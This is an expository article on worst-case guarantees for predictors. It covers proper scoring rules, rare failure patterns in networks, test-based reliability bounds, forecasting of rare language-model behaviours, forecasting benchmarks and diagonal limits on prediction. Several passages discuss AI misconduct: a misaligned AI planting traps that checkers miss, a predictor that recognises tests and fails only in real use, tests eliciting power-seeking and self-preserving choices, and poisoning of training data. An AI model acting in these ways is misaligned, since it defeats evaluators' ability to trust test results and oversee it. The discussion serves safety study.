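# Worst-case guarantees for predictors that answer questions about the world, and their limits

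## Predictors, questions and what a guarantee says

A predictor is a procedure that takes a question about the world and any past data, and returns an answer or a probability. A weather model that gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow is a predictor, and so is a language model that answers yes or no to a question about chemistry. A guarantee for a predictor is a proved bound on its error. An average-case guarantee bounds the expected error over questions drawn from a stated distribution. A worst-case guarantee bounds the error for every member of a stated set, which may contain questions, data sequences, networks or possible worlds.

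Most of the theorems here come from learning theory and computational complexity. Philosophers have argued for centuries about a version of the problem, known as the problem of induction. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, have taken it up more recently. They worry that a system that is almost always right can still do great damage when it is wrong.

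### Measuring how wrong an answer is

*Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) defines a predictor as a function from questions to probability distributions over the possible answers. For a yes/no question, the distribution reduces to a single number q, the probability of "yes". A loss is a number that measures how bad the forecast was, given the actual answer.

Suppose a predictor gives rain a probability of q = 0.8, and let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is a penalty of (q − y)², which is 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't. The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, which is 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it doesn't. The two differ greatly on confident mistakes, because a predictor that gives probability zero to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 but an infinite log loss.

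Both losses are what statisticians call strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define this for scores that a forecaster wants to make large; for losses it means that the true probability, and no other number, gives the lowest expected loss. If rain really has probability 0.8, the forecast of 0.8 has an expected Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while 0.7 and 0.9 both come out at 0.17. In general, for a true probability p,

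$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right. A perfect predictor, whose probabilities equal the true probabilities given the information it has, still incurs the second. Some plausible losses don't work this way. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a note by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, also lists the absolute loss |y − q|. Under that loss, the honest forecast of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.32, while a forecast of certain rain has an average loss of only 0.20.

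A theorem in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) shows that minimising an expected strictly proper loss recovers the true probabilities "almost surely", meaning for all questions except a set that has probability zero under the distribution of questions. This limits what propriety guarantees, because the predictor can give any answer to questions that the distribution never produces without changing its expected loss.

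### A predictor with a rare flaw

Suppose every question is a string of 100 bits with a definite yes/no answer, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ questions, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Suppose also that a predictor answers every question correctly and with full confidence, except when 40 particular bits match a fixed code. It then gives the wrong answer with equal confidence. The other 60 bits are free, so the predictor is wrong on 2⁶⁰ questions. That is more than a billion billion questions, but only 2⁻⁴⁰ of the total, or about 9 in 10 trillion. These questions form a failure pattern, meaning a set, possibly very rare, on which the predictor is badly wrong.

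If all questions are equally likely, the flawed predictor's average Brier score is about 9 × 10⁻¹³, which is nearly perfect, but its largest score on a single question is 1, the maximum possible. A predictor that ignores the question and always returns 50% scores 0.25 on every question, so its average and maximum are both 0.25. The flawed predictor is therefore better on average by a factor of about 275 billion, but worse on its worst question. The worst-case standard can thus reverse the ranking that the average-case standard gives.

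(The choice of loss matters too. Under log loss the flawed predictor's average is infinite, because a single infinite loss with any positive probability spoils the mean. Talwar assumes scores between 0 and 1 for the theorems and notes that log loss needs some adjustment to fit. If the predictor caps its confidence at 99.9999%, the failure pattern adds only about 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ to the average, and the cap itself costs some 80,000 times more.)

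The right standard depends on how much harm a wrong answer can do and on where the questions come from. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) divides alignment into a low-stakes regime, where no single action is catastrophic and the goal is good average performance, and a high-stakes regime, where avoiding worst-case failures becomes important. The flawed predictor works very well for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but if the questions ask whether a reactor is safe to start, a single confident and wrong "yes" could do more harm than all the correct answers do good.

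The failure rate of 2⁻⁴⁰ also depends on the uniform distribution of questions, not only on the predictor. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton says the main reason to care about tiny failure probabilities is that they can rise a lot when the distribution shifts. If a new source of questions happens to fix 30 of the 40 bits at the code's values and leaves the rest random, the failure rate rises to 1 in 1,024. Somebody who knows the code can make it 100%. Random testing would give little warning, since a billion uniformly random questions have only about one chance in 1,100 of including any failure.

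### Networks, specifications and certificates

Many modern predictors are neural networks. A network's architecture is its fixed structure of units and connections, including how many units it has. Training sets the parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that turn the architecture into a particular predictor. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, writes a network as $M_\theta$, where $M$ is the architecture and $\theta$ is the parameters.

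A network needs only a few units to contain the flaw described above. One unit can count how many of the 40 bits match the code, subtract 39, and output the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so it outputs 1 only when all 40 bits match. A couple of further units can then reverse the network's answer whenever this one is on. If the unit subtracts 40 instead of 39, it never turns on, because there are never more than 40 matches. The two networks have the same architecture, differ in one parameter, and give the same answers to all but a 2⁻⁴⁰ fraction of the questions. They show why someone might adopt the rule that ARC researcher Michael Winer works by, quoted in *ARC's research agenda*, against assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

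To prove that a predictor is free of failures, one needs a specification, which is a formal statement of what counts as an acceptable answer. "The output equals the true answer" is a specification only if one can already write down the true answers in formal terms. A weaker specification might require only that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. A certificate is a checkable proof that a predictor meets a specification on every input in a stated set.

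The crudest certificate is a complete table of inputs and outputs. For 100-bit questions, a computer checking a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years to check the whole table. A shorter certificate has to be based on the predictor's structure. The remark about 40 matches was based on structure, and it proved in one line of arithmetic that the reversing unit stays off for all 2¹⁰⁰ questions.

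The gap between a formula and a table also motivates the definition of "efficient". A procedure is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the question. For a question of n = 100 bits, n³ steps is a million, while 2ⁿ steps is about 10³⁰, which is far too many to run.

### For which questions, which networks, which worlds?

Two guarantees with the same error bound ε can differ greatly, because each specifies "on average" or "for every" in several places. Here f is the predictor, c(x) is the correct answer to question x, ℓ is the loss on one question, and L is the loss over all questions, taken as either an average or a maximum.

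| What varies | Average-case form | Worst-case form |
|---|---|---|
| The question x | $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\ell(f(x), c(x))] \le \varepsilon$ | $\forall x \in X:\ \ell(f(x), c(x)) \le \varepsilon$ |
| The parameters θ | $\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P}[L(M_\theta, c)] \le \varepsilon$ | $\forall \theta \in \Theta:\ L(M_\theta, c) \le \varepsilon$ |
| The world c | $\mathbb{E}_{c \sim Q}[L(f, c)] \le \varepsilon$ | $\forall c \in C:\ L(f, c) \le \varepsilon$ |

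Here D, P and Q are probability distributions over questions, parameters and worlds; X, Θ and C are the sets over which "every" ranges.

Start with questions. A worst-case bound implies the average-case bound for every distribution on X. The reverse holds only if the average is absurdly small: with 100-bit questions, all equally likely, the error rate has to fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰ before it rules out even one wrong answer. But a bound on the average for *every* distribution D is a worst-case bound, since D may put all its weight on a single question. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023) uses this contrast to set its own aim, a guarantee for a whole domain of inputs and all distributions across it, apart from earlier work that verified networks against fixed distributions. For a small network the stronger kind is within reach. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*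 (2024) treats a model with 64⁴ valid inputs, about 17 million, divides them into parts and bounds performance on each part, and from this derives a bound for any distribution over the valid inputs. (The step is sound where the bound for a part holds for each input in it.)

An average-case guarantee also inherits any errors in its distribution D. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) points out that nobody can fully describe the distribution of situations a self-driving car will meet, so any measured failure rate only approximates the real one.

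For networks, the worst-case form in the table is nearly always false, because almost any architecture of useful size has some setting of the weights that gives bad answers. People usually want a *method* that, given any weights θ, either certifies the network or reports a failure. This is a much stronger requirement than proving a guarantee for one trained network, where the prover can use any regularities that network has.

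Induction comes in because the guarantee must hold in every world compatible with the observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes that theory as an account of how an agent should use observations to arrive at correct conclusions. But observations are usually compatible with many worlds. Suppose that none of the questions in a long record contained the 40-bit code. The record fits a world in which the flawed predictor is wrong about the code questions equally as well as one in which the correct answers to those questions are reversed and the predictor is right about everything. The guarantee must cover both worlds.

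A guarantee also depends on whether the predictor is chosen before or after the world is known. For every world there is a predictor that makes no mistakes, namely the table of that world's answers, but this is useless because choosing the table requires already knowing the answers. No single predictor can avoid mistakes in every world if two of the worlds give different answers to the same question. Theorists therefore either assume a smaller set of worlds or ask for something weaker than correctness, such as low regret, which means that the predictor's total error is not much higher than that of the best predictor in a fixed set of predictors.

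Real theorems mix these choices. Talwar's definition of evaluability requires an evaluator to estimate a predictor's score accurately for every rule in a class of rules that might have generated the answers, every permitted distribution consistent with that rule, and even the most misleading predictor that a learner could build from the test sample. But the score is an average over questions, so an evaluator that met the definition could correctly report almost zero error for the flawed predictor.

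### Reasons for assuming the worst

People who argue for worst-case standards often have different reasons for doing so. Buck Shlegeris (2021) distinguishes several of these reasons in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, after noticing that he had confused two of them.

A rare failure can be likely to occur if something is searching for it. If ten clever people check a misaligned AI's proposals for hidden traps, the AI will probably find a trap they miss, even though such traps are rare among possible proposals.

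The situation is different when a process that isn't searching for failures draws from a space where most options are bad. Shlegeris's example is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to lower its loss. It doesn't search for misaligned networks, so if half of the networks it might find were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one would be about half. The risk depends on how common the bad networks are, and knowing that some exist isn't enough to tell whether training is likely to produce one.

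Cryptographers design for the worst case, such as an eavesdropper who reads every message. They don't believe this usually happens, but a method that works in the worst case also works in all the easier ones.

Safety work also has more leverage in some scenarios than in others. If the chance of success follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve in the amount of safety work done, a little extra work changes that chance in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of disaster. This effect is about 25 times larger at p = 50% than at 1% or 99%. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely should therefore concentrate on scenarios that are worse than expected, while someone who thinks it likely should concentrate on scenarios that are better than expected.

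Shlegeris also describes "Murphyjitsu", the patient removal of many unlikely dangers, such as a terrorist who joins the team that labels training data and poisons it. He guesses there are perhaps 100 scenarios about as plausible as that one. If each independently had a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 63%. His last reason, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, is the planning fallacy. People's plans are generally too optimistic, so a team that expects to finish its safety tests in a month should assume it will need longer.

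*An introduction to worst-case AI safety* uses "worst-case" to refer to particularly bad outcomes, which differs from all of these senses. It proposes looking for measures that make those outcomes less likely.

One reviewer complained that Shlegeris's essay lists replies to objections without finding the deeper differences between the arguments. Some of those differences lie in the quantifiers. An opponent who knows the 40-bit code can choose the question, so only a bound that holds for every question is useful against them. Ordinary training doesn't select weights for having such codes, so an average over the networks it might produce can be good enough. That average is no longer enough if someone tampers with the training, because an opponent then chooses the weights too.

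The cryptographer's reason fits most theorems about predictors. A bound for every question holds without any knowledge of D, and a bound for every world holds without knowing which world is the real one. The drawback is that the problem may have no solution in that form. Shlegeris's cryptographer accepts this, because either the method works against the eavesdropper or the attempt shows that some other way of keeping people from reading the messages is needed.

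## What a good test record shows, and when it is enough

Most of the evidence for predictors in actual use comes from tests, not proofs. Someone draws questions, checks the answers and counts the failures. Suppose the count is zero. If the n questions came independently from a distribution D, and the predictor fails on a fraction p of the questions that D produces, then the chance of n clean tests in a row is

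$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

This drops to 5% when pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. Any predictor with a failure rate above 3/n therefore had less than a 5% chance of passing every test, and statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound on p. The shortcut goes by the name "rule of three". A thousand clean tests give a bound of 0.3%, and a million give 3 in a million. (The 95% describes how often the method gives a true bound. It isn't the probability that this particular predictor's failure rate lies below the bound, which also depends on what one had reason to believe before testing.)

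Someone who plans to ask a billion questions and wants fewer than one expected failure needs p below 10⁻⁹, which takes about three billion clean tests, three times the number of planned questions. At a failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁹, a billion questions would still have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 300 billion clean tests.

The flawed predictor fails only when 40 bits of the question match a code, so a million random tests have about a 1 in 1.1 million chance of including a failure. If they include none, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in a million, which is correct but more than three million times the real rate. Someone who initially gave the flaw a 50% chance should still give it 49.99998% after a million correct answers, because a predictor without the flaw would have produced the same record. If the code were 20 bits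 long, the same tests would have a 61% chance of exposing the flaw.

### The argument from software reliability

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that critical flight systems have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

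In the same year Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take to demonstrate this kind of reliability. A system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Running one copy until it fails would take 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

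Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. For an observer who starts with a particular kind of complete ignorance about the failure rate, the probability that a system runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After a clean record of any length, there is thus only an even chance that the next period of the same length will be clean. After a thousand clean hours, the chance that the next billion will be clean is about one in a million. Nearly the same formula holds for questions if the observer treats all failure rates as equally plausible beforehand. After a million clean answers, the chance that the next billion are all clean is then about 1 in 1,000.

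An observer with a more favourable prior opinion gets a better reliability estimate, but that estimate then comes mostly from the prior opinion. Littlewood and Strigini give a case where 1,000 hours of testing support a median time to failure of a million hours only if the observer more or less believed that figure before the tests. Ordinary software gives some reason to start out less confident. In data they cite from large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

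Systems that people use rarely but can test quickly are an exception. If a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives over a million years of testing for a flight controller that receives ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for a system that receives one input a month. A predictor that somebody consults once a month on a grave matter could be such a system.

Cheaper computers have since made such testing easier. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very extensive tests, but argue that the doubt then moves to the test equipment and to the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each answer was right. For predictors, the oracle can matter more than the number of tests. An oracle that misses half the failures at random only doubles the bound, to 6/n. An oracle that makes the same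 mistakes as the predictor leaves no bound at all, however large n is. (They also reject the idea, which some later writers attributed to them, that testing has a fixed numerical ceiling such as 10⁻⁴. How much testing can support depends on the system and on the available evidence.)

### Extrapolating from near misses

A count of failures doesn't show how close each test came to failing. Language models usually choose their answers at random, so a model can pass a single test on a question that has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance directly, calling it the question's elicitation probability. They use the highest values in a small sample of questions to forecast the highest values in a much larger one.

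They first convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples, then suggests that the scores often have a simple tail:

$$\ln \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. They extend the line to the score that only one question in n should exceed, for an n far larger than the number of tests, and convert this score back to a probability.

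In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 questions for each of 19 topics in dangerous chemistry and biology. Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

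The average error was less impressive, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So the method is usually close, but it too has a tail of very large errors.

A second experiment tested whether instructions, such as telling a model to act as a health assistant, could make it choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 when no test had yet pushed the probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

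Jones and colleagues also show that the total risk can be high even when no single question is very risky. If 100,000 questions each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous answer, the expected number of dangerous answers is ten, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%.

All of this assumes that test questions and real questions come from the same distribution, and that the tail keeps its shape beyond the sample. Jones and colleagues checked the second assumption only up to three orders of magnitude. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly uses sampled questions to estimate the chance that the worst of n unseen ones exceeds a threshold, and it also draws both sets from a single distribution.

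The method would fail on the predictor with the 40-bit code even if both assumptions about the questions held. A million random questions will typically include a few that match 34 of the 40 bits, but the faulty unit outputs 0 unless all 40 match. These near misses therefore have the same elicitation probability as every other question, and there is no rising tail to extend. If the chance of error grew steadily with the number of matching bits, the highest scores would give a warning. A sample without that warning could come from a predictor with no flaws or from one whose flaws are abrupt, which is one reason to examine the weights or search deliberately for failures.

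### What a forecasting score reports

Public comparisons of predictors usually report an average score. Forecasting is a good place to see what an average leaves out, because later events show which answers were right and AI systems now forecast well.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. The difference in accuracy between the best system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The contest had hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

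In a separate Metaculus contest, ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points a question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for that lead, so it is no evidence of a real difference. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

These results are good evidence that the best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as very good humans, on average and on this kind of question, but poor evidence about their worst errors. Suppose one forecaster gives 90% on every question and is right 90% of the time, while another is always certain and is wrong 9% of the time. Both have an average Brier score of 0.09. But the second forecaster is completely confident in every error, and those errors could all fall in one subject, such as epidemics, without changing the average. ForecastBench publishes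 scores on a scale where, as Epoch AI explains it, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, and a single score like this can't show where the errors are.

The samples are also small for measuring rare failures. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's code, counts 57 resolved questions from prediction markets and 521 from datasets behind the superforecasters' score. The benchmark gives the two groups equal weight, so each market question counts about as much as nine dataset questions. Even if a forecaster made no gross errors on all 578 questions, the rule of three would only bound the rate of gross errors at about 1 in 190, assuming the questions were independent.

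With samples this small, a few outcomes can decide a ranking. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a noisy forecaster beats a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives average Brier scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket over 16 US Senate races, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%. If he had lost, the superforecasters' lead would have shrunk by about three quarters.

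Another difficulty with ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges, is that the AI systems answer different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Some superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* add that, with so many systems entering, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. That objection is weaker now that several companies' systems score close to the humans, but it still applies to a claim that any particular system is better than them.

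### When the tests stop resembling use

The questions may change after testing. Let D be the distribution of test questions and D′ the distribution in use, and suppose that D′ makes no question more than r times as likely as D did. Then for any set F of questions on which the predictor fails,

$$D'(F) \le r\,D(F).$$

A million clean tests followed by use with r = 10 therefore give a bound of 3 in 100,000, which may be good enough. But if people start asking a kind of question that the tests never included, r is infinite and the tests give no bound for those questions. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about operating systems in 1993. An operating system's reliability varies greatly from one site to another, and nobody knew how to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another.

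Most questions in forecasting tournaments are about whether an event will happen, but governments often want to know what would happen *if* they adopted a policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that the systems did significantly worse on them. Newer systems may do better, but their scores on ordinary questions can't show that.

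The inference can also fail if the predictor can distinguish tests from real use. This requires no intention to deceive, because a network can react to any feature that separates the two, just as the flawed predictor reacts to its code. For instance, AI forecasting companies rerun their systems on past events with snapshots of old data, so the dates distinguish these test questions from live ones. ForecastBench's dataset questions are similarly easy to identify. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) argues that developers now know the questions' form and sources and can prepare for them. Such preparation is a less serious problem than a predictor that behaves differently under test, but it also stops the score from being a guide to performance on other questions.

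How much it matters that a predictor can recognise tests depends on how often it mistakes a test for real use. Suppose a predictor fails on every question it classifies as real and on no others. If it misclassifies 1 test in 1,000, it has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests and then failing constantly in use. If it misclassifies 1 test in 10, the same number of tests is practically certain to expose it. But if it fails on only 1% of the questions it classifies as real, its chance of passing is again 37%, even though it still misclassifies 1 test in 10. An evaluator who finds that a predictor recognises most tests therefore still needs to know how often it misclassifies them, and to compare that rate with the number of tests, before judging whether a clean record is worthless.

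Testing on live questions removes the difference between test questions and those asked in use. Jones and colleagues suggest something close to this: using their method to monitor a model after release and to stop in time if the highest elicitation probabilities climb. But the predictor is already in use by then, so its users suffer the consequences of whatever the monitoring misses.

### Low stakes and high stakes

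The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes low from high stakes by whether people can accept failures in use and learn from them. In *Low stakes alignment*, he treats a situation as low-stakes only if what matters is the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Nobody then has to anticipate how the questions will change, because retraining corrects the system after each change and the errors it makes in the meantime do little harm in total. He calls the other part of the problem, where this doesn't work, "handling catastrophes".

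His formal version has three quantities. T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that a single decision can cost, and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from one. The goal is a total result that falls short of a well-aligned system's by no more than a constant times

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}.$$

Since this grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero.

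A bakery chain that uses a predictor to order flour and plan each day's baking fits the description well. Suppose the worst possible plan wastes £2,000, the tills show the correct answer by evening, and engineers retrain the predictor overnight, so k = 1. Without its constant, the formula allows a shortfall of £60,000 over 900 days, or £67 a day. Over 10,000 days, it allows £20 a day. A good average with continued correction is enough here, because a new railway station that changes what people buy would cause only a few bad days, and a failure that occurs once in a trillion questions isn't worth looking for.

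(The argument isn't a full proof even here. Christiano notes that the standard training procedure satisfies a bound of this form when the loss is convex, roughly meaning bowl-shaped with no false minima, and that the losses of neural networks aren't. He expects something similar to hold for them in practice, and thinks that the harder part is finding a good objective to train on.)

Suppose a predictor decides whether to shut down a nuclear reactor. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article mentions a requirement that the protection system of a proposed British reactor fail on no more than one demand in a billion. One missed shutdown could cost more than the reactor will ever earn, so ρ is enormous and the formula gives no useful guarantee. Retraining after the accident would be too late. Good average performance isn't enough, but a very large number of tests might still help, because demands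 are rare and simulation is fast. At a tenth of a second per test, a thousand computers could run three billion tests in three and a half days. The result would be only as good as the simulator, and if its designers left out one kind of accident, the tests would give no bound for that kind.

The division is less obvious when a single bad decision does little harm but feedback is slow. Suppose a forestry agency asks a predictor every day which trees to plant, the worst answer costs £2,000, and it takes 30 years to find out how good an answer was. The delay k is then about 11,000 decisions. Christiano's expression is smaller than the worst possible total loss, ρT, only once T exceeds k², which takes about 330,000 years here. The agency therefore can't rely on correction, and its situation isn't low-stakes in Christiano's sense, even though no single answer matters much.

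Even quick retraining can fail if people can't judge the answers. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days. Every decision is low-stakes, yet he thinks things could still go badly wrong through a long series of small changes that nobody understands. Retraining would continue on schedule, but the people supplying the feedback wouldn't know which answers to mark as wrong.

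## Why no predictor can be right about everything

More testing and faster correction can make a predictor fail less often, but they can't make it right about everything. For predictors that run on a computer, there is a short proof of this, and it holds even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data.

Take a predictor that reads a string of bits and guesses the next one. Suppose it is computable, meaning that a program carries it out and always returns an answer. Write p(x) for its guess after the string x, and build a sequence by working out each guess and writing down the opposite bit:

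$$x_1 = 1 - p(\text{empty}), \quad x_2 = 1 - p(x_1), \quad x_3 = 1 - p(x_1x_2), \ \ldots$$

The predictor gets every bit of this sequence wrong. The sequence is computable too, because a program can run the predictor, output the opposite of its guess, and repeat. Another predictor that contains this program gets every bit right.

For example, let the predictor guess whichever bit has been more common so far, and guess 1 if there is a tie.

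| Step | Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 01 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 010 | 0 | 1 |

The result is 0101…, a simple alternating pattern. A predictor that starts with 0 and then always guesses the opposite of the last bit gets every bit right. But the same construction, applied to that predictor, produces 1111…. That predictor gets every bit of this sequence wrong, while the majority predictor makes no mistakes on it.

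This is a diagonal argument, like the one the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) reduces Putnam's argument to a conflict between requiring a method to eventually detect every computable pattern and requiring the method itself to be computable. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) quotes a passage in which Putnam also pointed out that for every learning machine there is a better one. The better machine predicts the old machine's diagonal sequence for as long as the data match it, and copies the old machine after the first mismatch. It can therefore learn everything the old machine could, as well as the diagonal sequence. But the new machine has a diagonal sequence of its own, so there is no best machine.

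Giving probabilities instead of guesses doesn't help. The program can always choose a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 50%, so the predictor's Brier score is at least 0.25 at every step, which is no better than always giving 50%.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed getting around the conflict by averaging over all computable probability rules. If one of those rules generates the data, the average's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Putnam's argument doesn't apply to this method, but only because the method isn't computable, so nobody can run it.

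### How complex a general predictor must be

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, and Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, showed that no simple predictor can learn all the simple ones either. He measures the complexity of a sequence or predictor by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and says that a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. He proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more.

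The proof uses the diagonal sequence again. If the predictor's shortest program has k bits, its diagonal sequence can be computed by a program of k + c bits, where c is the fixed number of bits needed to flip the predictions. The predictor never learns this sequence, so the sequence's complexity exceeds n, and therefore k + c > n.

A predictor of roughly n bits is also enough. It stores a single value, h, the number of programs of at most n bits that produce output forever. For each prediction, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have written far enough, then copies its prediction from the first one that agrees with the data. Without h, it could not safely stop waiting, because some programs never write another bit.

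Legg's other main result is that, above some level of complexity, mathematicians can't prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level. Suppose a consistent formal system contained a proof that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to a billion. A program could search all possible proofs in order until it found such a proof, then print the predictor. The program needs a fixed part that describes the system and the search, plus a few dozen bits to write the number one billion. The printed predictor would then have a complexity far below a billion, which contradicts the first theorem. Legg estimates that for reasonable formal systems this limit applies from a complexity of around 1,000 bits.

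These theorems limit predictors less in practice than they seem to. Legg also describes one short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit some program reaches in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. The sequences that require complex predictors therefore take too long for anyone to compute very far. The short predictor is also impractical, because after 100 bits it may need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next guess. Whether an efficient predictor could do nearly as well is a separate question. The unprovability result concerns only the claim that a predictor learns everything up to a given complexity, so it doesn't rule out a certificate for a particular network on a finite set of questions.

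### Settling for calibration

A forecaster could aim to be calibrated, which is weaker than being right. Forecasts are calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and so on. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a forecaster with coherent beliefs must be certain of being calibrated. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that this certainty can't be justified for every possible sequence of weather.

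Let the real chance of rain depend on the forecast x through the rule

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x + \tfrac12 & \text{if } x \le \tfrac12,\\ 1 - x & \text{if } x > \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

Suppose a forecast of 30% makes the chance of rain 80%, a forecast of 70% makes it 30%, and no forecast matches the chance of rain it produces. Then if the forecaster keeps giving the same number, the frequency of rain on those days settles at a different number.

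Dawid replied with a simpler example, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points. If the forecaster's method is computable, so is this weather, and some other method would predict it perfectly. Dawid concluded that there is "no universal algorithm" for induction (quoted in Sterkenburg 2017).

Both examples assume that the weather can depend on the exact forecast. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can come as close to calibration as desired on any sequence fixed in advance. A simple method shows why randomizing helps. Suppose it has rained on 6 more of the "60%" days than the forecasts implied, and on 3 fewer of the "70%" days. The forecaster then says 60% with probability 1/3 and 70% with probability 2/3. Rain would worsen the 60% record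 and improve the 70% record, while a dry day would do the reverse. With these odds the two expected effects nearly cancel, whatever the weather does, and the remaining error shrinks as the possible forecasts are spaced more finely.

This guarantee holds in the worst case, but calibration is a weak standard. Foster and Hart (2023) give an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25. A calibrated forecaster can also fail badly in rare cases, because a few terrible forecasts among millions hardly change the frequencies. Foster and Vohra's theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the diagonal argument. As Legg notes, a program can simulate a randomizing predictor, estimate its probabilities and write down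 the less likely bit each time. The predictor then does no better than chance at guessing the bits, even if its stated probabilities are calibrated.

### Is there no free lunch?

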